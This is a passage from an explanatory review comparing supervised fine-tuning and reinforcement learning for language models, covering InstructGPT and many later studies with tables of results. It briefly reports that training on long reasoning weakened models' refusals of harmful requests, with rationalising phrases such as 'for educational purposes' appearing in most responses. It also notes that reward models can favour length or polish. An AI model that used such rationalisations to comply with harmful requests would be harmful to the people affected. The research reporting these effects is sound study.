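To test whether only the labellers who trained InstructGPT would prefer its answers, the researchers hired a second group who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. Its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the original labellers.

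That is good evidence against the narrowest kind of overfitting, but the new judges were similar to the old ones. They came from the same two suppliers and did the same paid task. None of them had written the requests, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. The original labellers were mostly English speakers from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model's behaviour on broader groups of users, and on questions where people disagree, needs more study.

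### French, code and false premises

Ouyang and colleagues also reported that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model had generalised to requests that people had hardly supervised. This would be valuable, because nobody can supervise a model on every task it might perform.

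The published evidence that InstructGPT can follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code is a handful of examples. When asked for a French story about a time-travelling frog, the model wrote one. It also explained what a list in a piece of code was for, though not quite correctly. The researchers picked the prompts and did not count how often the model succeeded. They mention that it often answered in English when instructed in another language.

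The examples also compare InstructGPT only with GPT-3, not with the SFT model, so they don't show whether training on 13,000 mostly English demonstrations would have been enough to produce a French story. It may have been, since GPT-3 could already do both tasks when prompted carefully.

InstructGPT generalised badly in other ways. It did worse when an instruction combined several conditions, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also tended to accept false premises, as in its answer about why people should eat socks after meditating. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because few of the training prompts contained a false premise, and they thought that deliberately collecting prompts on which the model failed could greatly reduce the problem. People usually propose the same remedy, more examples of the kind the model gets wrong, for models trained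 to copy human-written answers.

### Three ways of using one model

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF to find out which stage of training was responsible for generalisation, all using Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Best-of-16 is a useful comparison because it uses the same reward model as RLHF without changing the policy.

For summaries, Kirk and colleagues used the Reddit posts and comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, and again tested the models on news. For general instructions, they took models from AlpacaFarm, a collection of models and data that Dubois and colleagues released in 2023. The familiar test used new instructions generated in the same way as the training set. One unfamiliar test, AlpacaEval, used instructions from several public collections. The hardest test, which Kirk and colleagues made, contained instructions with several connected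 steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

GPT-4, instead of human judges, compared each of the model's answers with a reference answer. The score is the share of comparisons that the model's answer won.

| Test | Order of scores, best first | Did RLHF have a smaller generalisation gap than SFT? |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (familiar) | best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | |
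| News articles | best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | No, the gaps were similar |
| AlpacaFarm instructions (familiar) | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | No, the gaps were similar |
| Instructions with several steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Yes, clearly |

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every test, whether the inputs were familiar or new. A developer who cared only about quality would therefore choose RLHF, though its answers to any one prompt were less varied. It is much less clear whether RLHF generalises better in the narrower sense of losing less quality on new inputs. For summaries and AlpacaEval, its lead over SFT was about the same on new inputs as on familiar ones.

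When GPT-4 chose between RLHF and SFT answers on AlpacaEval, RLHF's win rate was about 3.5 percentage points higher than on the familiar instructions, and best-of-16 improved by a similar amount. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign of better generalisation that the generalisation gap had not shown. They also conclude that on easier shifts RLHF generalises about as well as SFT or slightly worse, and suggest that its advantage may grow with the size of the shift.

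That suggestion rests mainly on the multi-step instructions, which may not have been very new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely each test's prompts resembled the training prompts. AlpacaEval's prompts were less similar, while the multi-step instructions differed mainly in being harder. So RLHF may have helped the model more with difficult requests than with unfamiliar ones.

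Length could also have contributed. Kirk and colleagues mention that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, but they did not adjust these scores for length. A longer answer is more likely to cover every step of an instruction, and nobody has measured how much of the advantage on this test came from that.

In the instruction-following experiment, the SFT model had learned by copying answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The experiment therefore compares copying an RLHF model with adding a further round of feedback, and provides little evidence about a model that has copied only people. The reference answers also came from text-davinci-003, so a perfect copy of that model would have won half of its comparisons.

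Kirk and colleagues also ran separate summarising experiments with OPT, an older family of models from Meta, in sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on part of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest, for example training on posts about relationships and testing on posts about everything else. At the largest size, best-of-16 again did best and SFT worst. A change of topic or emotional tone made almost no difference to the SFT models, but they had more trouble when trained on short posts and tested on long ones. The judge was another reward model, trained on all the comparisons from the same dataset, so its scores probably reflected some of the same preferences as the reward models behind RLHF and best-of-16.

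### Checking GPT-4 against people

GPT-4 seemed a reasonable substitute for human judges. It matched labellers' earlier choices 72% of the time on Reddit summaries and 66% on news, about as often as labellers matched one another. Kirk and colleagues also had people judge a sample of the summaries in their own experiment, with two people judging each of 25 summaries for every combination of model and dataset. The table shows how often each model's summary beat the reference.

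| Judge | RLHF, Reddit | SFT, Reddit | RLHF, news | SFT, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

GPT-4 rated RLHF three times as highly as SFT on news, while people rated them equally. The generalisation gap between Reddit and news was larger for SFT in GPT-4's ratings (32 percentage points, against 16 for RLHF) but larger for RLHF in people's ratings (18 points, against 10 for SFT).

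The sample is too small to show that GPT-4 was wrong. Its 8% is two summaries out of 25, and the two gaps were fairly similar when it judged the full test sets. Kirk and colleagues considered the agreement good, because GPT-4 and the human judges made the same choice in about 70% of individual cases. But a judge can agree with people most of the time and still favour one method on one kind of text. It is also unclear from the human results whether RLHF's advantage on news in this experiment would hold in a larger test with human judges. Stiennon and colleagues had found such an advantage with human labellers, but they tested different models.

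### A partial replication in 2026

Janiak and colleagues repeated the instruction-following half of the experiment in 2026. They again started from LLaMA 7B and AlpacaFarm's demonstrations, but trained their own PPO model and added newer methods such as DPO. They used a larger Llama model to judge particular qualities of each answer separately. One was factuality, which they defined as being accurate and complete, and measured by how often the judge rated an answer at least as good as the reference. Human annotators agreed with the judge on factuality 78% of the time.

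The results give little support to the idea that reinforcement learning makes factual quality more robust. From the familiar instructions to AlpacaEval, the SFT model's score fell by 14 percentage points and the PPO model's by 17. On the multi-step instructions, where Kirk and colleagues had found RLHF's clearest advantage, the SFT model's score hardly changed and the PPO model's fell by about 2 points. These figures come from the less random of two sampling settings, and the other gave similar results. Janiak and colleagues write that SFT generalised worst on factuality, but this does not match the gaps they published.

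This does not refute the earlier result, because Kirk and colleagues measured overall preference and Janiak and colleagues measured a single quality, but it makes length a more plausible part of the explanation. Janiak and colleagues say that AlpacaFarm's PPO model, which Kirk and colleagues used, strongly tended to give long answers, while their own PPO model did not. They think that training theirs on safety data as well as ordinary instructions may have weakened the preference for length.

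The PPO model held up far better than the SFT model when harmful requests came from new datasets. But the SFT model had trained on no safety data, while the PPO model had learned from many comparisons of safe and unsafe answers. That difference in data could produce a large gap whatever the training method.

Comparing PPO with best-of-16 is fairer, since both used the same reward model. On one new set of harmful requests, with the more random sampling, the SFT model complied 91% of the time, best-of-16 74% and the PPO model 2%. The SFT model rarely refused, so best-of-16 had few refusals to choose from, whereas PPO could make refusals more common during training.

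### Method, data and judge

The studies differ in whose answers the SFT model copied, whose preferences trained the reward model and who judged the results.

| Study | Answers copied | Preferences learned | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Reddit users' | paid labellers' | the project's labellers |
| Ouyang and colleagues | contractors' | contractors' | contractors and a held-out group |
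| Kirk and colleagues, summaries | Reddit users' | Stiennon and colleagues' labellers' | GPT-4 |
| Kirk and colleagues, instructions | text-davinci-003's | human annotators' | GPT-4 |
| Janiak and colleagues | text-davinci-003's | general and safety comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B |

Any of these tests can partly separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning if it includes best-of-n. If best-of-16 does as well as RLHF, the reward model is enough to explain the improvement, as it was for summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. Stiennon and colleagues also found that best-of-n and PPO summaries were of similar quality when they earned the same average reward. RLHF did better than best-of-16 on general instructions and much better on refusals. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to add most when the SFT model rarely produces good answers, though Kirk and colleagues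 did not investigate why the ranking of the methods changed between their two tasks.

None of the tests in the table separates the effect of the method from that of the amount of human data. In each one, the feedback model was trained on demonstrations and then on human comparisons, while the SFT model received no additional human data to match. The feedback model could do better because comparisons are a better kind of data, because reinforcement learning makes better use of data, or because it had more data. To separate method from amount, a developer could allot the same labeller time to two models, using all of it on demonstrations for one and splitting it between demonstrations and comparisons for the other.

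The choice of judge can also favour models trained on feedback. When labellers with the same instructions supply the training comparisons and judge the test, the feedback model, unlike the copying model, has trained on something close to the test's marking scheme. InstructGPT's held-out labellers reduce this worry only slightly, because they did the same task for the same company. GPT-4 had no part in making the Reddit comparisons, so its preference for RLHF on familiar and new inputs is more independent evidence. But GPT-4 may share some of a reward model's preferences, such as for longer or more polished answers, and this is worth checking because the human sample on news was small.

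## Later experiments that compare copying with reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have returned to comparing copying with reinforcement learning, but mostly with verifiable rewards, so most of these experiments don't test human feedback itself. Verifiable rewards are convenient because a program can score any number of answers, including answers to versions of a task that training never covered, and it doesn't favour long or polished ones. Copying also has a narrower meaning here than it did for InstructGPT, because the demonstrations usually come from a solver program or another model.

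### A card game and a walk through New York

The best-known result is from Chu, Zhai and colleagues' *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that reads text and images, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number once to make 24. In V-IRL, it follows walking directions through real city streets, choosing at each step whether to turn, move forward or stop. Each task has a text version and one with images.

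The researchers then changed a rule between training and testing. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The navigation model trained with compass directions and was tested with relative ones, such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule, so the model had the information it needed. Other tests changed only the images, from black suits to red ones, or from routes in New York to 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

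Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computing power. One copy continued to imitate correct answers. The other trained with PPO, earning 5 points for a correct equation and losing 1 to 3 points for various kinds of failure. A checking program flagged this second model's wrong answers and let it try again, with at most five attempts in the card game.

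| What changed in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More SFT lowered every score in the table and reinforcement learning raised every one, but some of the differences are less impressive than they look. The figures for new cities match 3 of the 18 routes before further training, 2 after more SFT and 14 after reinforcement learning, so the loss from SFT was one route. The two rows on directions count correct steps, and in the version with images the model completed no more than 1% of whole routes after either method. In the text card game, reinforcement learning raised the score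 by 0.5 percentage points when the model had one attempt and by 6 points when it had ten.

The score of 1.3% is well below the roughly 17% expected from choosing at random among the six possible actions. A model that had only become worse at navigation should not do so much worse than chance, so this one had probably kept using the compass directions it had learned, regardless of the prompt.

Reinforcement learning still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues omitted it in the text card game, every run failed. The base model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checking program could not extract an equation, so there was nothing to reward. Too much SFT was also a problem, because reinforcement learning could not restore a navigation model's accuracy under the new rule after SFT had reduced it to less than 1%. The need for SFT depends on the base model, and the researchers acknowledge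 that DeepSeek had succeeded without it on a different one.

The researchers also tried more varied demonstrations, which included mistakes and messages from the checking program. SFT still made the model worse under the new card values, so they concluded that the problem was SFT itself, not its data. Later work has mostly challenged this conclusion.

### Better demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game with two smaller text models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They saw the same collapse and tried to explain it with a test in which the prompt gave a new rule but the program scored answers by the old one. When the prompt renamed the Sokoban moves, a Qwen model solved none of the puzzles under the new rule but scored 93% under the old one. It could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored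 the new names. Every training prompt had described the moves in the same words, so the model could copy the demonstrations perfectly without using that part of the prompt.

The researchers varied the prompts in the data by giving the four Sokoban moves random names in each example and using several values for the face cards. They also replaced bare answers with demonstrations that included the reasoning before the answer. The table shows the share of card problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved.

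| Training | Familiar rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| SFT with varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| SFT with both | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

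Lin and colleagues credit varied prompts with resolving the failure that Chu and colleagues found, but their figures only partly support this. Varied prompts helped when face cards were worth 5, but hardly at all when they were worth 11, 12 and 13, which is the change Chu and colleagues had made. In that case, the improvement came from reasoning. Varied prompts mattered more in Sokoban, where they raised the Qwen model's success rate with renamed moves from zero to between 84% and 92%. Reasoning alone raised it to between 22% and 80%.

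With both changes, SFT beat reinforcement learning on almost every test. The main exception was Llama's result with five cards. The Sokoban comparison is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning had not worked well there even on familiar puzzles, of which Llama solved only 43%.

The reasoning demonstrations came from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the correct ones. The experiment therefore shows that one model can learn by copying what another has learned through reinforcement learning, but producing the demonstrations still required reinforcement learning. Varying the prompts also makes the test more familiar to the model, and developers can do this only for changes they foresee, such as new names for the moves.

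### Longer training and stronger models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that training length can also decide the result. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little on some other tests and become worse at following instructions. This matched the results of earlier studies. After eight passes, most of the scores that had dipped were above the base model's.

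The number of passes mattered more than the number of examples. With the same number of training updates, a model trained with eight passes through 2,500 examples scored 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only when the researchers doubled the number of passes and also did not lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, during training.

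The next table shows the 14-billion-parameter model's scores after eight passes through different sets of about 20,000 demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning and answers | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, without the long reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
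| People's solutions to the same problems | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the human-written solutions made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. The solutions were short, uneven in quality and sometimes skipped steps, so the result shows how much conclusions about SFT can depend on the demonstrations, but not that human writing is bad to copy in general. The most surprising result is that practising the arithmetic game, which involves combining a few numbers to reach a target, also improved programming and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned procedures such as checking its work and going back when an approach fails.

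Smaller models benefited less from the same data. One with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse on every test, and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without its substance. Among the larger models, training on long reasoning also weakened refusals of harmful requests. Phrases that rationalised complying, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67% of responses after this training, compared with 31% after training without the long reasoning and 6% for the base model.

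They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same base model, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. They do not claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computing power and GRPO is sensitive to how developers set the reward. SFT also had a larger model's answers to copy.

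### Changing what SFT rewards

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, kept the demonstrations and changed the loss. They started by rewriting SFT as a form of reinforcement learning. Imagine that the policy writes its own answers and earns a reward only when it happens to reproduce the demonstration y* exactly. The SFT update is the same as the update from this process if the reward is

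reward = 1 / π(y | x) when y = y*, and 0 otherwise

The policy generates y* with probability π(y* | x), which cancels the division by that probability and leaves the ordinary SFT update. Viewed this way, SFT gives the largest rewards for reproducing the demonstrations to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and makes the model more likely to overfit unusual examples.

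Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives to that token:

loss = −[w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₙ log pₙ]

Here pₜ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position t. The weight wₜ has the same value, but training treats it as a fixed number when calculating the update. A language model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a demonstrated token has a probability of 1%, ordinary SFT pushes its score up with a strength of 0.99, and the new loss with a strength of 0.0099. At 50% the strengths are 0.50 and 0.25, and at 90% they are 0.10 and 0.09. With the new loss, the model therefore learns almost nothing from demonstrated tokens to which it gives a very low probability.

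The researchers trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems and averaged each model's scores across five mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with the new loss. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 1.0% to 6.3% with SFT and to 11.0% with the new loss. Across the five models, the gain from the new loss was between 1.7 and 7.5 times as large as the gain from SFT.

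They also compared the new loss with reinforcement learning on the smaller Qwen model. Ordinary SFT on the model's own correct answers gave an average of 24.0%, while PPO reached 28.7% and GRPO 32.0%. Fine-tuning on the same self-written answers with the new loss reached 35.4%.

The new loss did worse than SFT on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while the new loss lowered it to 30.1%. This fits the formula, which gives less weight to tokens the model finds improbable, including those that state facts it doesn't know. The large gains in mathematics may also be partly due to the data. The demonstrations came from an earlier version of the collection whose human-written solutions gave Ren and colleagues such poor results, and giving less weight to improbable tokens may protect a model from poor examples. Most of the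 evidence also comes from new problems in the subject the model had trained on, which is an easier test than a changed rule or a new subject.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), groups this method with others that treat SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning and borrow techniques from it. Other methods mix the two more directly, for example by giving the model the opening of a demonstration to copy and rewarding it for how it finishes. Jiang and colleagues found a shift towards such combinations in studies published from 2023 to 2025. They recommend SFT when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely succeeds at it, but still consider SFT more likely than reinforcement learning to reduce generalisation.

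### Whose answers, and how many

In most comparisons, reinforcement learning also uses far more answers than SFT. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed this advantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of task, where reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did less well, but it came close to reinforcement learning when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000.

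SFT matched reinforcement learning when the researchers added about 98,000 wrong answers, which made the total number of answers equal. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these answers still contain useful steps. SFT beat reinforcement learning with the best mixture, which took 90% of its answers from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model. As with the Sokoban demonstrations, SFT did best when it copied the results of reinforcement learning.

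*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with SFT on only the base model's own answers. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and then report a result, such as a count or a sum. SFT used every correct answer from 192 attempts at each problem, and GRPO was applied to the same problems. Chaudhry registered the main predictions before training, and tried nine settings for SFT on each set of problems but only one for GRPO.

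GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher than SFT on new problems of the same kind. In the main comparison, GRPO scored 77.8%, SFT 66.9% and the base model 67.3%. Collecting fresh SFT answers from the improving model three times closed about 30% of the gap. The base model seldom solved hard problems, so the SFT data contained few answers to them, and GRPO's advantage was concentrated on these problems. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not enable it to solve others. Given 64 attempts, the base model could already solve 98% of a sample of the test problems.

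These results provide little evidence about generalisation to harder problems. GRPO also led on those problems, but the length limit cut off between 20% and 55% of its answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion.

The two studies are compatible if the source of the answers matters as much as the method. Hou and colleagues copied answers from a model that reinforcement learning had improved, while Chaudhry copied them from one it had not yet improved. The figures from Wu and colleagues also fit this explanation, since ordinary SFT on a model's own correct answers trailed GRPO by 8 points. But the changed loss overcame that deficit without better answers, so the source can't be the whole explanation.

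Other recent results are mixed. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training Llama-3.1-8B on one task about the model itself and testing it on a wider set. All three training recipes that included SFT made the model worse, even when reinforcement learning followed, while all three that used only reinforcement learning improved it. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), models had to call software tools with arguments in the right language. On one part of the data, the best SFT checkpoint produced correct calls 67.4% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the best GRPO checkpoint.

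Much of the loss in the self-modelling experiment came from gibberish, which the tests scored as zero. Unusable output may also explain one of Hou and colleagues' results. After SFT on one answer per problem from the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model was not giving its answers in a usable form. Some reported failures of generalisation may therefore be failures to follow instructions or produce the right format. These failures still matter to users, but they don't mean that the model has lost the underlying skill.

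### From checkable answers to human preferences

SFT does worst when the training prompts all take one form, the answers show no working, and training continues until the model ignores changes in its instructions. SFT can match reinforcement learning when a capable base model trains for long enough on varied prompts and good worked answers. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when there are no such answers to copy, provided the model sometimes succeeds and a program can score its answers.

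The findings about SFT apply fairly directly to human feedback, because SFT works the same way regardless of what reward the other method uses. They also suggest that the collapse in the card game is a poor guide to InstructGPT. OpenAI's demonstrations answered thousands of different requests, so its SFT model could not have done well in training by ignoring the instructions, and any weakness it had on new requests probably had another cause.

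The findings about reinforcement learning carry over less well to training with human feedback. A program that checks sums is equally accurate throughout training, however strange the policy's answers become, but a reward model is trained on comparisons of older answers and may be less accurate on new ones. Most of these experiments also gave SFT correct answers to copy, which developers can't collect for open-ended requests when people disagree about what a good answer is.

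Chaudhry's controls show that a misdirected reward can reduce accuracy. When GRPO rewarded any answer that clearly stated a result within the length limit, right or wrong, accuracy fell from the base model's 67.3% to 63.7%. Random rewards reduced it to 47.7%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 78.7% in the matching run. Each control was a single run, but all three runs used the same policy, problems and algorithm. A reward model trained on human choices is far more informative than a format check, but it can also favour features that often accompany good answers without making them good. Reinforcement learning then strengthens those features along with the qualities people wanted.

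## Proposed explanations of the difference

In RLHF, the policy learns about people's preferences only through a reward model trained on the comparisons. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) asks why this intermediate step should help. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and it may contain less. The new answers the policy writes don't add any, because no person judges them. DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so one might expect it to do at least as well as RLHF.

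### Why the detour should make no difference

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scoring rules. A policy scores an answer by how probable it makes that answer. Training must also find the exact optimum at each stage. The result then holds no matter how few comparisons there are.

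Suppose the scores that best explain people's choices among three summaries are 0, 1 and 2. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the policy that best fits those choices makes each summary about 2.7 times as likely as the one scored just below it, so their probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Reinforcement learning on the same scores, with a bonus for varied answers in place of the KL penalty, produces the same probabilities. A second version of the theorem covers training with a reference model, but also assumes that the model can represent the best possible DPO policy.

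In practice, training a reward model first gave better results than training directly on human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used the DPO loss for both methods, so a difference in algorithm could not explain the result. In the direct method, they trained an SFT model on the human comparisons. In the on-policy method, they generated 25 summaries of each post with the same SFT model, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair for DPO. They had trained the reward model from the same SFT model on the same human comparisons.

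GPT-4o judged the results, and the on-policy method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The direct method did not catch up after a second pass through the human comparisons. Using the reward model could also improve a policy that had already trained directly on the same comparisons, without new human judgements.

Both methods learned from comparisons, so the experiment can't show why comparisons might be better than demonstrations. It isolates the value of having a reward model score new answers.

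### Five explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations. The simplest is that a model learns more from its own answers than from other people's or other models'. They consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain what the model gains when the reward model's scores contain no new information. In principle, someone could calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling any answers.

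The difference may also arise because DPO doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference model on answers that the comparisons don't cover. But other researchers added an explicit KL penalty to DPO and didn't completely close the gap. SimPO, which has no reference model, does well on several benchmarks, and both methods in the Reddit experiment used the same restraint.

On-policy answers might also make a good policy easier to find, just as extra numbers make a sudoku quicker to solve even when the original ones already determine the solution. If so, more on-policy answers should help more. But when the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts used for on-policy training, the win rate barely changed.

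Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrower set, in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose between them. A reward model trained on this set still improved a policy that had already trained directly on the same comparisons, so varied data was not essential to the improvement.

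In the same test, when the SFT model had written the fixed pairs itself, direct training did about as well as on-policy training from the same starting point. This result fits the first explanation better than Swamy and colleagues allow, because the original gap may have come partly from whose answers the direct method used. But GPT-4o had also replaced the human labellers, so the source of the answers was not the only change.

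The fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model's scores with those implied by a DPO policy's probabilities. The ordinary reward model was better both at choosing among new summaries in best-of-n sampling and at predicting held-out comparisons from the original dataset. Better generalisation to unfamiliar answers can't be the root cause if the reward model was already better on familiar ones.

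### A judge may be simpler than a writer

The remaining explanation is that judging a summary is a simpler skill than writing one, and so takes fewer examples to learn. Swamy and colleagues give a maze as a clear example. A reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which direction to take in every cell to find the way out from anywhere in the maze.

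A maze of 100 cells with four directions in each has 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or about 10⁶⁰. If the reward model is limited to rules of the form "reach this cell without crossing a wall", there are only 100 possible rules, and the comparisons only need to pick out the right one. Reinforcement learning then finds the directions. Direct training has to use the same comparisons to choose among all 10⁶⁰ policies, most of which are not the best policy under any simple rule.

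The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training finds the exact optimum and isn't biased towards simple solutions. Real neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. DPO can't easily take advantage of this, because its score for an answer is a sum of scores for individual tokens. To give each token the right score, the model has to predict how well the rest of the answer could turn out, which is much the same problem as writing it.

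Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a larger one did no better. They then looked for tasks on which the advantage of on-policy training should disappear. When they limited summaries to two words, which made writing hardly harder than judging, on-policy training improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

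In another test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears in the same order in the model's summary. A good judge would need to have learned the reference summary for every post, and a model that had learned it could write it out. On-policy training did not improve the policy, but an extra pass of direct training did, so the policy had not reached its limit.

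The researchers predicted both results, but there are other ways to explain them. Two-word summaries may differ too little in quality for any method to gain much. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate, which would remove the advantage of any method that relies on one. Their explanation also implies that the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to train the model that writes the summaries directly. The gap stayed about the same size at every amount of data they tried, and they suggest that summarising needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains. They conclude only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the other five.

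### Sensitivity to wording

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that DPO's scores, which they call an implicit reward model, are worse because the model has to learn to write as well as judge. A correct answer can score well while remaining very unlikely, because its score depends on how far its probability has risen above the reference model's.

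With β at 0.1, for example, correct answers can score one point higher than wrong ones if their probability rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the reference model would write a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new policy would write one only about once in 45 million, even though it could judge answers perfectly.

An experiment confirmed this using a problem believed to be much easier to check than to solve. Each model had to recognise a route through a network of points that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward model chose the correct route 99.3% of the time and an ordinary reward model 98.0%. The implicit reward model's policy never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

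Razin and colleagues instead attribute the difference to implicit reward models' dependence on exact words. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward model, by contrast, scores the particular tokens. When training makes one word more likely, it can make words with the same meaning less likely.

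To demonstrate the problem, researchers trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still always right. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far less than the 50% expected from guessing, so training had taught them to prefer disagreement when the wording changed.

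Tests on real preference data showed the same pattern, but less strongly. After training on general chat, ordinary reward models usually did better than implicit ones when responses were paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, but implicit reward models did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or programming. If this is the main reason that training a separate reward model helps, it helps with new wording, and we shouldn't expect it to help much with new subjects.

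Razin and colleagues show that a model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. But they measure how well reward models rank answers, and RLHF also has to produce a policy that writes good ones, so these results don't refute Swamy and colleagues' whole argument.

### Staying close to the starting model

The explanations so far concern what a model learns about preferences. Reinforcement learning may also do less damage to what the model already knows than training on human-written answers does. Unfamiliar requests often depend on abilities from the original training, so a model that keeps more of those abilities should respond better, even if reinforcement learning teaches it nothing extra.

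*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage by training models on one task and testing them on others, including mathematics and safety. The training tasks were following precise instructions, answering general knowledge questions and playing an arithmetic game. SFT trained the models to imitate correct answers from a larger Llama model, and GRPO trained them with a verifiable reward. The table shows changes in percentage points, where a negative loss is a slight improvement.

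| Model and training task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
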